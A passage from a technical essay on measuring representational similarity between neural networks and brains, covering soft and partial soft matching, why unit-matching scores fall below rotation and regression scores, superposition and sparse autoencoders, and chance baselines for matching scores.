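The score can't exceed one, but it can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as normalised between zero and one. For example, if two layers have one unit each, and those units give the same responses with opposite signs, the only valid plan matches them and the score is −1.

Larger layers rarely come close to this. Spreading the weight evenly over all pairs is always a valid plan, and its score is the plain average of every correlation in the table. The best plan does at least as well, so the score can be negative only if that average is negative. A layer with hundreds of units responding to many different things will nearly always have enough positive correlations to keep the score above zero.

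Scores on held-out inputs can also fall slightly below zero. This is an ordinary sign of no correspondence and doesn't mean the code has a bug. Matching on absolute correlation keeps the score between 0 and 1 only on the inputs used to choose the plan.

### Two readings of the same score

More troublesome is that researchers compute two different quantities from the optimal plan and use the same name for both.

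Khosla and Williams correlate units pair by pair and then average the correlations, weighted by the plan. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* uses the same definition. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, however, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) first use the plan to average the responses of each unit's partners, then correlate that average with the unit's own responses. Kapoor and colleagues also define alignment this way in their 2025 comparison of vision networks.

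A layer with two units and a layer with one are enough to separate the two readings. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, and let the only unit of the other layer be

$$y=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each of the two units must send its half of the weight to y, so only one plan is possible. Both units correlate with y at 0.707, so the plan-weighted average correlation is also 0.707. The average of the two units' responses, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, is y on a smaller scale, so its correlation with y is exactly 1.

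The general relation between the two readings is simple. Write $z_j$ for the weighted average of the partners of $y_j$:

$$z_j=N_y\sum_i P_{ij}\,x_i.$$

The plan-weighted score is the mean of $z_j^\top y_j$ over all units j. Correlating after averaging gives the mean of $z_j^\top y_j/\|z_j\|$. Because $z_j$ is an average of curves of length 1, its length is at most 1, so dividing by $\|z_j\|$ raises a positive $z_j^\top y_j$ or leaves it unchanged. If each unit has k uncorrelated partners of equal weight, $\|z_j\|$ is 1/√k and the second score is √k times the first.

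For layers of equal size, an optimal permutation gives each unit one partner, so there is nothing to average and the two readings agree. The choice of reading therefore doesn't affect comparisons between two training runs of the same architecture. The readings differ when the layers have different sizes, the case soft matching was designed for.

I would call the difference more than a technicality if the score is meant to show that single units correspond.

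In the example, y is one of the two axes that a 45-degree rotation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would produce. Under the second reading, this mixture gets a perfect score, although neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has a copy in the other layer.

Another drawback of correlating after averaging is that the result depends on which layer's units are averaged. Predicting y from $x_1$ and $x_2$ gave 1, but predicting $x_1$ and $x_2$ from y gives 0.707 for both. The result can also depend on which of several equally good plans the software returns. In the comparison of X with Z, half of each X unit's weight must go to units it doesn't resemble. Correlating after averaging gives 0.707 if that half goes to a single unit, but 0.866 if it is spread evenly over three. The plan-weighted score is 0.5 in both cases.

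Thobani and colleagues start from the plan-weighted reading, which they describe as the expected correlation between two units drawn at random according to the plan. They then predict the target unit from each of its partners by simple regression and average the predictions using the plan's weights. In the example, the average is y/2, which has the right shape but half the size, so it explains 75% of the variance in y. This gives a score of 0.75, whereas the earlier scores from the same plan were 0.707 and 1.

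Thobani and colleagues found that this form of soft matching predicted one subject's responses from another's less accurately than linear regression did, in mice, people and simulated networks. Part of the gap arises because the formula shrinks the prediction whenever the weight is split. Regression would have predicted y perfectly.

### Leaving some units unmatched

Soft matching has to find a place for every unit, including broken recording channels and units that really do exist in only one of the networks. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax this requirement. Their plan moves only a fraction f of the weight:

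$$\sum_j P_{ij}\le\frac{1}{N_x},\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}\le\frac{1}{N_y},\qquad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}=f.$$

Each unit may send or receive any amount of weight up to its share, including none. One way to solve the problem is to add dummy units to the layers and discard any weight that goes to them.

To choose f, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla compute the plan with the smallest total distance for a range of fractions and look for the bend in the resulting curve. For example, two layers of four units might have three pairs that correlate at 0.9 and a leftover pair that correlates at 0. The distance for each pair is the cosine distance, which in this example is 1 minus the correlation.

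| Fraction matched | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.325 |

The first three pairs add 0.025 each to the cost, and the last adds 0.25. The method locates the bend by adding the costs on either side of each cost and subtracting twice the cost itself. This gives 0 at a fraction of 0.50 and 0.225 at 0.75. The method therefore picks 0.75 and leaves out the last pair, which raises the average correlation of the matched pairs from 0.675 to 0.9.

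Partial matching does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as the three-network example shows. With f = 0.5, partial matching can match half of X's weight to the copies of X's units in Z at zero distance, and it can do the same for Y. X and Y are then both at distance 0 from Z, even though they are unrelated to each other. The same result was an argument against semi-matching. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla therefore present the method as a comparison tool rather than a true metric, and they mention newer variants of partial transport that restore the inequality.

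### Simulations with known counterparts

To test the method, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla built artificial layers in which they knew which units matched. They made the matching units from sparse mixtures of the same hidden factors but drew the mixing weights separately, so the units were similar but not identical. The remaining units were random noise.

One simulation compared a reference layer X of 100 units with two candidate models. Model A contained counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units. Model B had 100 units, 80 of which matched units in X.

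| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 160 | 100 |
| Units with a counterpart in X | 100 | 80 |
| Soft-matching score | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft-matching score | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Soft matching ranks Model B above Model A, although Model A shares more units with X. This is mostly because the 100 genuine counterparts in Model A can receive only 100/160, or 62.5%, of the weight, whereas those in Model B can receive 80%. Partial matching drops most of the noise and ranks Model A first.

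(The formula that Kapoor, Williams and Khosla print for the partial score adds up the weighted correlations without dividing by f. They describe the result as an average, though, and a jump from 0.339 to 0.715 is possible only if they divide. Leaving out weakly matched weight cannot raise an undivided total by that much.)

Whether Model A should rank higher depends on what its 60 extra units are. Ignoring them is clearly right if they are faulty channels in a recording. But if they compute something X does not, they are a real difference between the networks, and the lower soft-matching score reflects it.

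A partial score means little unless the matched fraction f is reported with it. The method keeps the best matches first, so on the inputs used to choose the plan, the average correlation can only rise or stay level as f shrinks. A model with a few excellent matches could therefore outscore one with many good matches if the first model's curve bends at a smaller f.

That fraction can also differ from the share of units with a partner. In another simulation, the two layers had 120 and 190 units, including 100 genuine pairs. Each pair can carry at most 1/190 of the weight, so all 100 together carry at most 53%, even though they include 83% of the smaller layer's units. The bend in the curve came at 90/190, or 47%, which excluded the noise units but also about a tenth of the weight that the genuine pairs could have carried.

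### Voxels and preferred images

In real data the correct matches are unknown, so the evidence is less direct. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large set of brain scans of people looking at photographs, and matched the voxels of one person's visual areas with those of another. As they lowered the matched fraction, the remaining voxels had higher noise ceilings, which measure how reliably a voxel responds when an image is repeated. The alignment score also rose, as it was bound to. The increase in reliability is the informative result, because the matching procedure had no access to the noise ceilings. A second pair of people showed the same pattern.

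They then pooled the voxels of two visual areas in each person and checked how often matched voxels came from the same area. The six areas were the ventral (v) and dorsal (d) parts of V1, V2 and V3, which are early stages of visual processing. For comparison, they ran ordinary soft matching on all voxels and on only those with a noise ceiling above a fixed threshold. Here are eight of the 15 pairs of areas.

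| Areas pooled | Soft matching | Partial matching | Share kept by partial matching | Noise-ceiling threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 | 42% | 0.863 |
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 | 71% | 0.906 |
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 | 76% | 0.855 |
| V1d and V3d | 0.803 | 0.878 | 76% | 0.828 |
| V1v and V3v | 0.798 | 0.853 | 97% | 0.815 |
| V1v and V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 | 98% | 0.913 |
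| V2v and V2d | 0.869 | 0.879 | 98% | 0.896 |
| V2d and V3d | 0.638 | 0.643 | 99% | 0.643 |

Partial matching was more precise than soft matching in all 15 combinations, but ten of the gains were 0.01 or less. The largest gains came where partial matching discarded at least a quarter of the voxels. The simple reliability threshold of 0.3 did better than partial matching in eight combinations, worse in six and equally well in one. Filtering by reliability is therefore a serious alternative when researchers can measure reliability directly. Partial matching has the advantage when they have no repeated measurements, or when a voxel is reliable but has no counterpart in the other brain.

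The same team also used the method to rank units by how well they match. The slow way is to remove each unit in turn, recompute the soft matching and see how the score changes. Testing all n units once takes time of order n⁴ log n. A single partial matching takes time of order n³ log n, and removing the sets of poorly matched units it identified improved alignment almost as much as removing those found the slow way. This held both for voxels and for channels in two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random starts.

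A shortcut that takes less computation is to average each unit's partners using the ordinary soft-matching plan, correlate the average with the unit, and keep the units with the highest correlations. This applies the second reading of the score one unit at a time. It performed poorly, discarding units that were important for the alignment.

The most intuitive check compared the preferred images of matched channels in the two ResNet-18 networks. To produce each image, the team adjusted the pixels of a starting image until the channel responded as strongly as possible at its centre. They sampled pairs from the 10% of units with the most matched weight and from the 10% with the least. Well-matched pairs produced nearly identical images, and poorly matched pairs produced visibly different ones. Since the matching used only responses to photographs, the synthetic images provide a separate test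 of it. However, the published comparison shows only example images from a few layers, with no measure of similarity across all pairs. Rotating one network's axes lowered the alignment of the best-matched units, as it did for whole layers.

### When the cost curve has no clear bend

Kapoor, Williams and Khosla call their method for choosing the matched fraction a practical heuristic, not a formal rule. It works when units with a counterpart are sharply separated from units without one. If match quality declines gradually, the cost curve has little curvature anywhere, and the point the algorithm selects may reflect numerical noise.

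A typical symptom is a chosen fraction close to one end of the range. They advise looking at the curve and checking how strong its curvature is at the selected point. If there is no real bend, they suggest summarising the whole curve, for instance by the area under it, instead of picking one fraction.

Their voxel results may include such cases. The method kept at least 95% of the voxels in 11 of the 15 combinations. Nearly all voxels may have had a counterpart, but a failed search for a bend would give the same result. The simulations are an easy test because their noise units are unrelated to anything.

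The choice of cost function is less of a concern. Replacing cosine distance with squared Euclidean distance left the conclusions unchanged. This is guaranteed for tuning curves of length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the same plan minimizes both.

### Matching layers as well as units

Networks can also differ in how many layers they have. The usual approach compares each layer with every layer of the other network and keeps the best match, which may use one layer repeatedly and ignore others. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) applies soft matching twice. It first computes the soft-matching cost for every pair of layers, then uses those costs in a second transport problem, in which each layer of a network with L layers holds 1/L of the weight. The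 running time is of order L²n³ log n.

Shah and Khosla score the result by reconstructing each unit from its partners in all the matched layers and correlating the reconstruction with the original on held-out inputs. For the language models Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, this gave 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer used only its single best match. But averaging raises correlations here just as it does within a layer. When they shuffled the layer plan at random, the score was 0.510, slightly above the single best match. The shuffled plan also scored above the single best match in three of their other five pairs of language models.

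In brain scans, where both people have the same set of visual regions, the best plan pairs the regions one-to-one, so there is no averaging across them. For one pair of people, the two-level method scored 0.244 and the best single match scored 0.245, while shuffling the plan lowered the score to 0.135. The main benefit of the two-level method there was that its plan matched each region to the same region in the other person, which the separate best matches did not do.

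## Why unit-matching scores are lower than rotation and regression scores

When researchers compare the same two layers in several ways, the permutation score is usually the lowest. The Procrustes score, which allows one layer's axes to rotate to fit the other, is higher. The linear regression score, which allows any linear map, is usually a little higher still. This ordering is partly a mathematical necessity and partly an empirical finding about networks.

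All three methods look for a matrix M that brings YM as close as possible to X. They differ only in which matrices they allow. One-to-one matching allows permutation matrices, Procrustes allows orthogonal matrices, and regression allows any matrix at all. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, as Khosla and Williams point out, and every orthogonal matrix is a linear map. Hence

$$\min_{\text{any } M}\|X-YM\|\;\le\;\min_{\text{orthogonal } M}\|X-YM\|\;\le\;\min_{\text{permutation } M}\|X-YM\|.$$

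A search over a larger set can always fall back on the best matrix from the smaller one, so it can't do worse.

### How well the best rotation can do

The best rotation has an exact formula. Suppose again that every column of X and Y has mean zero and length 1, and write $C = X^\top Y$ for the table of correlations between the two layers. For an orthogonal matrix Q,

$$\|X-YQ\|^2 = 2N - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(CQ),$$

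where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best rotation is therefore the one that makes Tr(CQ) as large as possible.

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, $C = USV^\top$, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the singular values. The trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

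$$\mathrm{Tr}(CQ)=\mathrm{Tr}(USV^\top Q)=\mathrm{Tr}(S\,V^\top QU)=\sum_k s_k W_{kk},\qquad W=V^\top QU.$$

W is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most $\sum_k s_k$. It reaches that maximum when $Q = VU^\top$, which makes W the identity matrix.

For a permutation matrix P, Tr(CP) is the total correlation of the pairing that P describes. Since P is one of the allowed rotations, the permutation score s obeys

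$$s=\max_P \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Tr}(CP)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k.$$

The permutation score cannot exceed the average singular value of the correlation table. In the earlier three-by-three example of one-to-one matching, the singular values are 1.48, 0.46 and 0.29, which average 0.743. The permutation score is 0.683.

The difference can be much larger. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two uncorrelated units, and let the other layer hold the same two responses with the axes turned by 45 degrees:

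$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&-0.707\\0.707&0.707\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values are 1, so the best rotation fits perfectly. The best pairing matches $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, and each pair scores 0.707, so the permutation score is also 0.707. With four uncorrelated units, a rotation can spread each of them evenly over four new axes, which lowers the permutation score to 0.5, while the best rotation still fits perfectly.

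A similar bound holds for soft matching between layers of different sizes. The score is at most the sum of the singular values divided by $\sqrt{N_xN_y}$, because no transport plan can multiply a vector's length by more than $1/\sqrt{N_xN_y}$. In the earlier example of layers with two and three edge and colour detectors, the bound is 0.99 and the soft-matching score was 0.83.

Semi-matching doesn't fit into this ordering, because it can match two units of X to the same unit of Y and a rotation cannot. Suppose X has two identical units, and Y has one copy of that unit and one unrelated unit. Semi-matching gives 1, but the best rotation gives only 0.707. Regression also gives 1, because it can use a unit of Y more than once.

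### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality applies only to the squared distance on the inputs used to fit the map. Published scores often use a different measure. Kapoor et al. and Wu et al. fit the map by minimising distance, then report the average correlation between each target unit and its prediction. A rotation can change the lengths of the columns, which correlation ignores, so a map with a smaller squared distance can have a lower average correlation.

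For example, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ correlate with each other at 0.5, and let the table between the layers be

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| $x_2$ | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The permutation score is 0.600. The best rotation turns the axes by just under 5 degrees and raises the average inner product to 0.602. But it also lengthens the first column and shortens the second, and the average correlation falls to 0.590, below the permutation score. Reversals like this are small, and published differences between permutation and Procrustes scores are usually far larger. Regression cannot score lower than permutation on the fitted inputs, because least squares maximises the correlation for each target unit separately.

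Nesting does not guarantee that a more flexible map will score higher on held-out inputs. For two layers of 512 units, regression fits 262,144 weights and a rotation has 130,816 free angles, while a pairing only chooses which units to match. If one layer were a reordered copy of the other plus some noise, the pairing would already be the right map. The extra freedom of the other maps could then only fit the noise, and with few inputs they would score lower on new ones. So when a more flexible map scores higher on held-out inputs, that is evidence that the layers differ by more than reordering and noise.

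The guarantee also doesn't extend to measures on other scales. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that ignores rotations, has the linear form

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}.$$

CKA depends on squared correlations. Suppose the units within each of two layers are uncorrelated, and each unit correlates at 0.5 with one partner in the other layer and at 0 with the rest. The permutation score is then 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. In the 45-degree example, CKA is 1 and the permutation score is 0.707. Either score can be higher, so a permutation score lower than CKA means nothing by itself.

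Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) raises the same difficulty because it averages over weighted sums of units, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible between the two layers, instead of over the units themselves. Two common variants also treat directions differently. SVCCA first keeps only the directions that account for 99% of the variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the original responses. The same two layers can get different CCA scores depending on which directions count, and none of those scores is an upper bound on the unit-matching score.

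### The three scores in trained networks

Kapoor and colleagues computed permutation, Procrustes and regression scores on the same layers. Their main comparison used the convolutional image classifiers ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained each architecture twice from different random starts, for 80 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images. They then compared each convolutional layer in one trained network with the same layer in the other.

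They kept only the central pixel of each channel's map and used five-fold cross-validation for all three scores. For scores that depend on the direction of the comparison, such as regression, they averaged the results from both directions.

In all four architectures, the regression score was highest, the Procrustes score was slightly lower, and the permutation score was clearly lower. All three fell with depth. In each ImageNet network, the permutation score was between 0.72 and 0.80 in the best-matched layer and between 0.20 and 0.29 in the worst-matched layer. Kapoor and colleagues say that alignment in deep layers stays above 0.5. This can only refer to the Procrustes and regression scores, so in the deepest layers a rotation probably recovers about twice as much correlation as a pairing of units does.

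Allowing rotation does not by itself give any two networks a high score. Average Procrustes scores were 145% higher for trained networks than for untrained ones in the first half of the layers, and 494% higher in the second half. The difference is smaller in early layers because they compute a nearly linear function of the image even before training.

The same ordering appeared outside these classifiers:

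| Networks | Responses compared | Regression and Procrustes | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifiers | centre of each channel | close | clearly lower |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | class token | close | lower |
| Pythia-160M language models | sentence embeddings | nearly identical | lower |

The class token is an extra position in a vision transformer that gathers information from the whole image. The team trained the transformers on ImageNet for 25 epochs from different random starts, and alignment again declined with depth. They also tested Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using models that differ only in their random seed and sentences from a standard test of semantic similarity. Alignment in these models stayed high across the layers. Two ResNet50s trained without labels also had similar regression and Procrustes scores.

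Regression can stretch and shear the axes as well as rotate them, so its small advantage over rotation suggests that twin networks have nearly the same geometry. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that rotations account for most of the variability between networks. This is a fair description of the map between two layers, but it doesn't imply that training leaves the axes at arbitrary angles. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the permutation score in nearly all the convolutional layers but left it about the same in the vision transformers.

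### A different pattern in human visual cortex

The gap between matching and rotation nearly disappeared when the same team compared people's brains. They used scans from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset (six pairs) and the 1,000 photographs that all four had seen. They compared V1, V2, V3, V4 and the high-level ventral stream, a large area involved in recognising objects. They used soft matching because the number of voxels differs from person to person, and they divided every score by the region's noise ceiling.

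Alignment between people's brains fell from the early regions to the later ones, as it did with depth in networks. But soft matching scored nearly as high as Procrustes, and regression scored well above both. Kapoor and colleagues take the small gap between soft matching and Procrustes to mean that voxels are already aligned across people, so a rotation can improve the match only a little. They suggest that removing the remaining differences requires stretching or shearing, perhaps because people's brains are organised differently or because the region boundaries don't correspond exactly.

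The gap may also be small for other reasons. The study's version of soft matching averages each voxel's partners before computing the score, which tends to raise it. Rotation is also hard to estimate from these data. The high-level ventral region contains 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person, so a rotation has tens of millions of free angles and only 1,000 images to determine them. A badly estimated rotation could score little better than a good matching even if the voxels were not especially well aligned.

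Measurement noise might explain part of regression's advantage. If many voxels share a signal but have independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise, and regression can use that average to predict every one of them. A rotation cannot, because its new axes must stay perpendicular and it preserves the noise along with the signal. Overfitting cannot explain regression's advantage, because the shortage of images affected regression too and it still predicted held-out responses better.

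A voxel also pools the activity of many neurons, so good voxel matching shows that two people's brains have similar coarse maps of which areas respond to which stimuli. It doesn't show that their individual neurons correspond.

### What can open the gap

A permutation score can be low for several reasons, and only some of them leave the Procrustes score high. The table gives all three scores for small, idealised layers, assuming unlimited data and no correlations other than those described.

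| How the layers differ | Permutation | Procrustes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, axes rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent noise, so that each pair correlates at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half the units are identical, half have no counterpart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One edge and two colour detectors against two edge and one colour detector | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Six features, combined in different pairs by three units | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

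Noise and missing partners lower all three scores by the same amount, so they can explain why a permutation score is below 1 but not, on their own, why it is below the Procrustes score. Partial soft matching, which leaves out poorly matched units, therefore addresses a different problem from the one that rotation solves.

A permutation score can be lower than a rotation score even when the axes are not rotated, as the layers of edge and colour detectors show. Every unit in either layer has a perfect copy in the other, but the numbers of copies differ. A permutation therefore has to pair a colour detector with an edge detector, which lowers the score to 0.67. A rotation fits perfectly because it can merge two copies into one axis or split one unit over two. Li and colleagues suspected a similar effect, using the hypothetical example of one network with six units for faces and another with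 five.

In the last row, the first layer's units respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while the second layer's units respond to features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Each unit shares at most one of its two features with any unit in the other layer, which limits their correlation to 0.5. Each layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Unlike a rotation, superposition also prevents regression from succeeding, because a linear map generally cannot turn three combinations of six features into three different combinations.

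Researchers can try to tell these causes apart by choosing new axes for each network independently and then matching those axes. If the score rises, the two networks share structure that one-to-one matching of their units missed.

### Unmixing with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the responses are as statistically independent as possible. It first whitens the responses, which removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. It then rotates them until their distributions along the new axes are as far from a bell curve as possible, since mixtures of independent signals tend towards a bell curve. If two layers are rotated versions of the same independent signals, ICA should recover the same axes from each, apart from their order and signs.

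*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* applies this to pairs of models trained separately. It reports errors, so lower is better. Each error is the average distance between the two models' responses to the same input after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two responses.

| Pair of models | Permutation | Rotation | Regression | ICA, then matching | Share of the gap closed by ICA |
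|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. "Rotation" here also allows a change of overall scale. The last column compares the drop in error from permutation to ICA with the drop from permutation to rotation. For Pythia, these drops are 0.017 and 0.069.

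ICA chooses each model's axes without using the other model. Only the final matching step uses both models, and plain permutation includes that step too. A reduction of 25% to 59% is therefore good evidence that part of the gap comes from directions that the two models share but spread over their units in different ways.

Undoing a rotation may not explain the whole reduction in the gap, though. Whitening also stretches and shrinks directions by different amounts, while the rotation in the table can only scale them all by the same factor, and the comparison doesn't test whitening alone. The remaining gap is even harder to interpret. ICA could fail because the models' features are not independent, because its search stopped at a poor solution, or because the models share a space but no special axes within it.

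The masked autoencoders also do not fit the pattern that Kapoor and colleagues found, in which a rotation is nearly as good as a linear map. Replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map reduced the error by 67% in one pair and 54% in the other, compared with 13% for Pythia and 15% for ResNet-18. These errors were measured on the data used for fitting, which favours regression, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, it is unsafe to assume that the pattern holds for every kind of network.

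### Unmixing with sparse autoencoders

ICA can find at most as many axes as there are units, so it cannot separate features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, can separate them by turning a layer's responses into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructing the responses from the latents. Only a few latents may be active for any one input, which encourages each latent to represent a single feature.

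*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* begins with the effect of superposition on permutation scores. Suppose the units of both layers are weighted sums of the same uncorrelated features, with the weights in the columns of two matrices, $A_x$ and $A_y$, each of length 1. The correlation table is then

$$C=A_x^\top A_y,$$

so the permutation score depends only on how similarly the two layers combine the features. If each unit in one layer responds to a single feature and each unit in the other responds equally to n features, the best correlation is $1/\sqrt n$. For three features, that is 0.58.

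To check whether such differences arise in practice, the researchers trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two networks of each size, with the same task and design but different random starts, and compared them on the features that both had learned. Almost every unit's mixture of those features correlated at less than 0.5 with the mixture in its best match in the other network.

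They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and applied soft matching to the latents. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, and it approached 1 at 32 units, where both networks had learned nearly all the features. At 8 units it fell, which the researchers attribute to the small number of features the two networks shared. The unit-matching score was therefore low in these networks mainly because they mixed features differently.

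The evidence from full-sized networks is less uniform. One study matched an intermediate layer and a deep layer between pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet, using 50,000 images.

| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | score fell | score rose |
| ViT-B/16 | score rose | score rose more |

The researchers suggest that deep layers represent rarer and more complex features, which are well suited to superposition. The intermediate ResNet50 layer may already be fairly unmixed, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating its features. That would explain the results, but the features of these networks are unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders could be building new representations instead of separating old ones. A sparse autoencoder could also undo an ordinary rotation, so a higher score after using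 one does not show that superposition caused the original low score.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, which would lower the score between latents even if the networks shared every feature. This makes the increases more notable. However, they show a correspondence between latents and don't change the low correspondence between the original units.

### Superposition lowers rotation and regression scores too

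When features are in superposition, different mixing lowers Procrustes and regression scores as well as unit-matching scores, so all of them understate how much the networks share. In the example of six features in three units, the regression score is 0.71 although the features are identical. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* found signs of this in real networks. Regression generally predicted one network's units better from the other network's latents than from its units. Using latents instead of units also improved predictions of activity in one person's high-level visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16, with similar patterns in three other people.

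When the researchers replaced the units with latents in both networks, regression scores usually fell. They suspect that the errors of the two autoencoders compound, and that the larger number of latents adds spurious or redundant dimensions that complicate the regression. They argue that even an imperfect separation helps soft matching because its scores start so low.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how large the effect can be. They assumed that two layers of m units each respond to the same n uncorrelated features, with independent random weights. For m smaller than n, they found that the expected CKA is roughly

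$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

With 1,000 features and 100 units, that is about 0.09, even though both layers contain the same features. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two layers' tables of similarities between inputs, has the same limit, and regression behaved similarly in the paper's simulations. If the features are sparse enough, they can still be recovered exactly, so the low score doesn't mean that the layers have lost them.

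The ranking of networks can also change. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs of networks that shared only some of their features had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the networks that shared all their features compressed them into fewer units.

Independent random weights are close to a worst case for unit matching. Networks with the same design and data may mix their features in related ways, and Liu and colleagues note that some kinds of tuning recur across individual brains and even across species. Kapoor and colleagues also found high Procrustes scores in early layers, which fit poorly with fully independent mixing.

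In their test on real networks, Liu and colleagues compared the pretrained image encoders DINO and CLIP. In most pairs and layers, regression predicted one network better from the other's latents than from the other's raw responses. But they trained the autoencoders on both networks together, partly to reconstruct each network from the other's latents. The latents were therefore trained for the same task on which they beat the raw responses, so this result is weaker evidence than results from studies that unmixed each network separately.

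## Chance baselines and what each one tests

A permutation score of 0.2 might mean that two layers have weakly matching units, or it might be due to chance. The score is the highest average correlation among a huge number of possible pairings, and some pairings correlate well by chance. Researchers therefore compare it with a null distribution of scores, which they build by destroying the relation they want to test and repeating the whole computation many times. They can choose among several relations to destroy, and each choice tests a different claim.

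### How high unrelated layers score

Shuffling the rows of one response matrix removes any relation between two layers of N units, because one network's response to a photograph of a dog may now be paired with the other's response to a photograph of a bridge. Each entry in the correlation table then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of about $1/\sqrt{M}$, where M is the number of inputs. Its distribution is close to a bell curve as long as no unit's responses depend on a handful of inputs.

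With 1,000 inputs, a typical accidental correlation is only about 0.03. But each unit has N candidate partners, and the matching looks for the best. For N normal variables $Z_j$ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and any positive number t,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j Z_j]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_j Z_j}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_j}\big]\;=\;N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, which gives the tightest bound, leaves

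$$\mathbb{E}[\max_j Z_j]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The average over any one-to-one pairing is at most the average of the row maxima, so the expected score is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/M}$. This bound doesn't require the entries to be independent, so it holds even when a layer's units are correlated.

When the entries are independent, the best pairing gets close to the bound. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, prove this with a greedy procedure that goes through the rows in order and takes the largest entry among the columns still free. Late rows have few columns left, but most rows still choose from a large number, and $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ changes very slowly with the number of choices m. The average per pair therefore approaches the same limit. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) also gets its lower bound from a greedy procedure.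 For large layers, then,

$$s_{\text{shuffled}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{M}},$$

which is 0.11 for 512 units and 1,000 inputs. Doubling the number of units raises it only to 0.12, while using four times as many inputs halves it.

The formula is a leading-order result and is somewhat too high for layers of realistic size. The largest of 512 standard normal variables averages about 3.04, compared with the formula's 3.53, and the greedy procedure averages about 2.71 per pair. The actual figure for 512 units and 1,000 inputs therefore lies between 0.086 and 0.096.

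For sparse units, which respond to few inputs, the formula can give a chance score that is much too low. Suppose every unit is active on just 5 of the 1,000 inputs. Two unrelated units that share one active input have a correlation of 0.196. Any given pair has about a 2.5% chance of this, so with 512 candidates nearly every unit can have such a partner, and the chance score is at least 0.2. In *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022), Lifshits and Tadevosian extend the theory to entries that are not normal. Shuffling the real responses is easier in practice and keeps each unit's own distribution.

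### How high randomly rotated layers score

Now suppose that the two networks do have the same units, and rotate the axes of one of them at random. Let the N units of X be uncorrelated, with columns of length 1, and let Y contain the same units. The rotated layer XQ has axes

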